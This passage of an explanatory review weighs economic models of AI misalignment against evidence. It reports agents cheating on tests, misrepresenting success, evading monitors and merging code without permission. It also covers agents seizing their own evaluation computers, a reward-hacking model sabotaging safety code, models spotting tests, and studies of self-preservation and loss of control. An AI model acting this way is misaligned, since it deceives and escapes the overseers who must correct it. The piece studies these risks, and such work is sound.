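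The AI research group EleutherAI has a more detailed model of the work that AI systems do to build their successors. It divides this work into cooperative work, which makes the next systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative work, which makes them harder to oversee and correct. Each kind tends to produce more of itself, but cooperative systems also produce some uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. People and cooperative systems find and fix part of the uncooperative work, while uncooperative systems develop ways to avoid detection.

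In a simplified version, suppose 5% of the output of cooperative systems is uncooperative by accident, both kinds of work reproduce equally well, and fixes convert 15% of all new uncooperative work into cooperative work. The uncooperative share then settles at about 22%, whatever its starting value. If fixes convert 30%, it settles at about 10%. If they convert 15% but uncooperative work reproduces 20% faster, it settles at about 41%.

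EleutherAI's full model starts with a 5% uncooperative share, and in the central case the share rises to about 25%. The group treats anything above 10% as high risk. Any one of these changes would keep it below that line:

- halving the leakage
- cutting the rate at which uncooperative work reproduces by about 30%
- tripling the effort that goes into monitoring
- fixing known problems about six times as fast

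Faster fixing has limited benefits, because people can't fix what they haven't found. Even with extremely fast fixes, the share stays at about 8%.

The result also depends on how much of today's misbehavior spreads to later systems. EleutherAI assumes that all of it does, although it says this isn't true yet. If only a tenth did, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%. The model doesn't include a takeover or any AI deciding whether to rebel, so a high share indicates a danger to human oversight but not what the systems would do without it. EleutherAI warns that the model is less reliable once that share is large.

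### What a believer and a sceptic can learn

Growiec and Prettner list experts' estimates of p(doom) that run from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). In the models of Jones and Gan, people at the two ends of that range would choose very different policies even if they accepted the same equations. This makes the models useful for checking whether someone's policy fits their stated beliefs. For example, someone who believes the risk is 10% but opposes any spending on safety must think that such spending hardly works or that lives are worth far less than governments assume. But the models give neither side a reason to change its estimate, because the estimate is an input. Models that derive an AI's choice could provide such a reason if their inputs were known.

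EleutherAI's model comes closest to a prediction that could separate the two sides. It implies that newer audits will find more misbehavior in an old AI system than earlier audits did, and EleutherAI found support for this in documents Anthropic published about its models. But a sceptic would expect the same, since better tests usually find more faults.

Measuring misbehavior when AI contributes as much as people to AI research would be more informative. Across EleutherAI's simulations, 35% end with a low uncooperative share. The figure is 60% among simulations in which observed misbehavior at that point is no higher than today, and 29% among the rest. Such a measurement would give both sides a reason to revise their views, but only if they already accepted the model's rates. To settle those rates, they would need evidence from outside the model, such as audits of real systems or perhaps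 asset prices.

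## Which of the variables can be measured

Applying the loyalty inequality to a real AI system requires knowing what the system gains by doing its work, how much it values control, how likely a takeover attempt is to succeed, and what the system would lose by failing. Nobody has measured any of these directly. Researchers have instead counted how often AI agents cheat, tested whether they respond to rewards, and judged how much damage they could do if they tried. Economists have also looked in bond prices for signs that investors expect AI to transform or end the world.

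### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task, is the easiest sign of divergent goals to count. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the highest rates, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan wants the rate very close to zero because agents have many chances to cheat each day. An agent with 50 chances a day would cheat about once every two and a half days at Astra's rate and about twice a day at the Claude models'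 rate.

These figures depend heavily on the test. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, has its own measure, CheatBench. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest rate at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Gemini and DeepSeek are at 75% and Grok is at 78%. Opus 5.5 therefore cheats almost three times as often on CheatBench as on Gray Swan's test, and Gray Swan ranks four OpenAI models ahead of it. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit the cheating. If so, the rate reflects the conditions of the test as well as the model's goals.

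Agents may behave differently in ordinary work than in either test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitors, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. Some agents merged code without permission, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It has 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The list shows that the behavior occurs but can't give a rate, because nobody counted the sessions that went well. Counts can also miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of cheating that its software found in agent tests, but warns that the software may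 have missed others.

An agent's cheating is weak evidence of how much it would value control. In the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, compare this to a takeover attempt. They say the agents followed almost the same course, but didn't see people as obstacles to overcome or aim for a full takeover. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two sceptics of doom estimates, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. The loyalty inequality doesn't require volition, only a prize that the agent acts to get. A cheating rate doesn't distinguish an agent that breaks in to raise its score and then stops, which has a small prize in view, from one that keeps its access for later use, which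 may have a large one.

The best evidence that cheating can lead to worse behavior comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to fake good behavior, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to weaken the code about 12% of the time. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

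The same experiment also shows why a cheating rate can be misleading. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior went away. Two models could cheat equally often and differ greatly in how much they misbehave in other ways. A low rate is also ambiguous because, according to Christiano and Wiblin, models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

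### Whether agents respond to rewards

Every principal-agent model assumes that the agent changes its behavior when its payoffs change. Phelps and Ranson's 2023 shopping experiment is too old to show whether current AI models do this.

A 2026 experiment in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* tested two models on 60 personal-assistant tasks, in 240 runs. Adding persuasive language about incentives to the prompts had no detectable effect on how often the agent succeeded (*p* = 0.62, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 62% of the time). Giving the agent more resources on hard tasks raised its success on the hardest kind from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. But more computing power improves an agent's work whether or not the agent has preferences. The experiment is therefore evidence against motivating an AI with words, but it doesn't show that an AI will work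 harder for a reward.

A more direct test is to predict the point at which a self-interested agent would change its choice, then check whether it does. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses this approach. Two agents share a team reward, and each can make a query that helps the team at a cost to itself. With the main settings, the team does better if both agents query, as long as a query costs less than 0.30. Below that cost, an agent whose own share of the team's output is too small would still gain by not querying. The experiment varies the cost for five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and separately varies the agent's share while holding its partner's behavior fixed. An agent that ignored its own share would not match the agent in the bonus example, regardless of how well it worked.

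Some parts of a contract are much easier to measure than motives. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) treats the amount of text a model generates while reasoning as its effort, and measures how accuracy rises with effort for several open models on mathematics and general knowledge questions. In the paper's model, the principal pays the agent a share of the value of the result. If the agent won't work for a share below 4%, the principal's best offer is 20%, the square root of 0.04. Simulated principals and agents settled close to the predicted contracts. But those agents were simple learning programs that tried different choices and kept the ones that paid, so the programmer had set payment as their goal.

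Rewards during training change model behavior. Agarwal and colleagues cut the share of wrong answers by adjusting penalties as they trained a small model, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that frequent audits reduce the rents that models extract from flawed scoring. The models in the 2026 paper have only 1 to 2 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and the paper makes no causal claim about real economies or regulators.

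Changing a reward in training changes what the AI pursues, whereas Salib and Goldstein propose offering property and contracts to an AI whose goals are already fixed. Their proposal needs evidence that finished models keep to a deal because of what they will get from it, and experiments on training can't provide that evidence.

### How likely a takeover attempt is to succeed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Its argument corresponds closely to the loyalty inequality. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm, which both concern the chance of success. Its claim that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely concerns the prize. According to the blog post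 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk of such a catastrophe from "very low" to "low".

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. METR (2025) had also found a low risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, partly because of their limited capabilities.

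In the terms of the inequality, the reviewers think the chance of success is small, and they know much less about the prize. Their conclusion is therefore reassuring for now, but someone has to check it again for each stronger model.

The review was also light, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Access has since improved. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a companion report, for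 which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

The bargaining models depend on how fast power is shifting, and this is the nearest anyone has come to measuring it. But nobody knows how much a doubled pace of research would change the odds of winning a conflict each year. In the five-year example, peace lasted if the AI's chance of winning rose by no more than 12.5 percentage points a year, and doubling the pace of research might raise it by 1 point or by 30.

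Outside the companies, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that could let an AI escape control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold in real use. They concluded that loss of control was "weakly plausible", meaning that there is evidence for it but the evidence has serious flaws, not that it is unlikely.

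The evidence was broadest for strategic deception, with seven assessments, and weaker for self-preservation and persuasion. The two studies on whether AIs can copy themselves without help reached opposite conclusions. No study did well on the question of real use, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties can do so under responsible research practices; an experimenter can't, for example, let an AI escape to find out whether it can.

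Their choice of studies probably favors striking results, since they selected some for their influence, and studies that find nothing attract less attention. This gives sceptics a reason to discount even the weak positive verdict. However, the studies cover only systems available up to mid-2025, so one finding may already be out of date. The best study counted against situational awareness, an AI's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. The results may disagree partly because the tests measure different things, since a model can recite facts about itself from its training data without using them, or spot a test without knowing much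 about itself.

### Asking language models for the numbers

Few of these inputs have measured values, so Pinter asked leading language models to suggest scenarios and plausible parameter ranges for the one-sector version of the economy in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. The language models' central values imply a single outcome in which AIs divert relatively little computing capacity, and the risk of a common disaster adds little to the diversion. Their adverse values imply much greater losses.

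Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and says that identifying what AIs prefer would take careful econometric work. The exercise does make the assumptions explicit, so another economist can replace any value and rerun the economic model. But the language models' estimates are very weak evidence about AI, because the models learned from human writing, which contains no measurement of how much an AI values passing a test compared with its owner's profit. Agreement among several models adds little, because they learned from much the same text. They are also estimating how badly systems like themselves behave, and a misaligned system would benefit from giving a low figure.

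In Pinter's illustration with two outcomes, the good outcome disappears if the weight on the side task rises by 18%. No survey of language models can measure that weight precisely enough to detect such a change.

An experimenter could estimate the weight from behavior instead. Agents would choose between honest work and cheating on a test, while the experimenter varied how much the honest work was worth to the firm. If the agents cheated less when honest work was worth more, the rate of change would give a rough value for the weight. If the rate of cheating didn't change, prices could not influence the agents' choices.

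### What interest rates can show

In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) to infer what investors expect from AI. People have less reason to save for the future if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them. They therefore lend less and borrow more, which raises real rates. Chow and colleagues argued that if long-term rates are low, investors expect neither outcome soon.

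In the first case, nobody expects a boom, but everyone might die before a bond is due. A bond is worthless to a dead lender, so a 10% chance of extinction lowers its price by 10%. The table shows how many percentage points the extinction risk adds to the bond's yearly yield.

| Chance of extinction before the bond is due | 30-year bond | 10-year bond | 3-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
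| 10% | 0.35 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 6.9 | 23 |

A possible boom has a similar effect. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, a 10% chance that growth rises from 2% to 10% a year for 30 years adds about 0.3 percentage points to the yield on a 30-year bond.

A test based on real interest rates can detect large, imminent risks but is hardly sensitive to small or distant ones. The 30-year real yield on US government bonds rose from about 1.6% at the end of 2022 to about 2.5% in late 2025. If extinction risk explained the whole rise, investors would put the chance of extinction within 30 years at about 24%. But in those years central banks raised rates to fight inflation and governments borrowed heavily, so AI may not explain any of the rise.

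In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. If each release had made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction, yields should have risen. This counts against AI as the explanation for the overall rise in yields, though the sample includes few releases.

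Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover could be as high as 50% without significant further precautions. If enough investors shared that view, and expected the takeover to be fatal and to come within a few years, they would have pushed short-term real yields far above anything seen in these markets. Either the investors who believe this control too little money to affect prices, or very few people believe it. Prices don't show whether the belief is wrong. An investor who expects extinction can gain by borrowing and spending now, but lenders limit how much anyone can borrow, and nobody could collect on the bet after an extinction.

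Even a sharp rise in interest rates would leave most of the takeover argument untested, because investors would push rates up whether they expected a boom or a catastrophe. Interest rates can therefore help test whether investors expect AI to become far more capable, which is the first step of the argument, but not whether an AI would gain by taking control.

### Why today's measurements may not carry over

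One reason for caution is that an AI might behave well only while its odds are poor. Other reasons apply even if no AI is doing this.

Tests of AI capability are becoming less informative. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, so they no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that METR tried and failed in June 2026 to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks without help. If the chance of success depends on capability, the best available estimate of that chance is lost when capability can't be measured.

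Developers may also train their models on the behavior that the tests measure, which would give safety scores the same proxy problem as watch time. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the alignment tests. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to take control.

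Anthropic lists two further limits to its own assessment: capabilities and dispositions might change suddenly as models grow, and models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Sudden changes would make any trend line unreliable, and if models recognize more tests than the company believes, each measurement behind it would be unreliable too.

Sceptics can point to Gray Swan's test, where the lowest cheating rates came from new OpenAI and Anthropic models that are among the most capable. Bergemann and colleagues showed that people can manage AIs of unknown ability much more easily if bias falls as ability rises. If the pattern held across many generations and on tests that developers never trained against, it would be good evidence that bias does fall this way. So far it rests on one set of 25 scenarios, and CheatBench ranks the models differently.

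### What would count against each model

A model that derives a result from its assumptions can't be false the way a forecast can, but observations can show that it doesn't apply to the AI systems people build.

| Model | Observation that would count against applying it |
|---|---|
| Hidden effort and bonuses | Agents behave the same when their own reward changes |
| Incomplete proxy | Outcomes that the proxy leaves out keep improving as AI pushes the proxy higher |
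| Takeover option | Agents pass up staged chances that they believe are real and likely to succeed |
| Bargaining between rivals | AI's odds in a conflict change slowly, or people can reliably commit to a deal |
| Market discipline | Agents cheat just as often when honest work is worth more |
| Selection | Traits that help an AI spread do not become more common from one generation to the next |
| Taxing instead of seizing | AI can make more from people's land and energy than it could collect from people in tax |

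The incomplete proxy is the easiest to check, because companies already optimize proxies on a huge scale. A video service could compare users' well-being before and after it strengthened its recommendation system, as long as it measured well-being separately and didn't train the system on that measurement.

The selection models are much harder to check because the changes they predict can be tiny. In the example based on Ely and Szentes, the best variant gained about 0.5% per generation. If 4% of systems had such a trait, about 4.02% would have it one generation later, and detecting that difference would take around 8 million tests of each generation. Researchers would have to compare systems many generations apart. They would also have to use the same test throughout, because two existing tests of the same Claude model gave results almost 7 percentage points apart.

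An experimenter could test the takeover option by staging opportunities to take over and raising the apparent odds of success from 1% to 50%. If the agent's behavior didn't change, that would be evidence that the prize was small, unless the agent had noticed the staging. The experimenter could partly check for this by asking the agent afterwards whether it suspected a test, or by reading its reasoning for signs that it did. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the unedited reasoning of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such access allows the second check, as long as the reasoning a model writes down still reflects how it decides.

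Hudson's model, in which an AI can kill everyone and take their goods, is not in the table. Its result follows if an AI wants all the goods and can take them, so only observations about what AIs want and can do could count against applying it. Similarly, the models that calculate how much to spend on reducing the risk of catastrophe take the probability of catastrophe as given. Data could show that safety research works better or worse than Jones or Gan assume, but data on spending could not reveal that probability.
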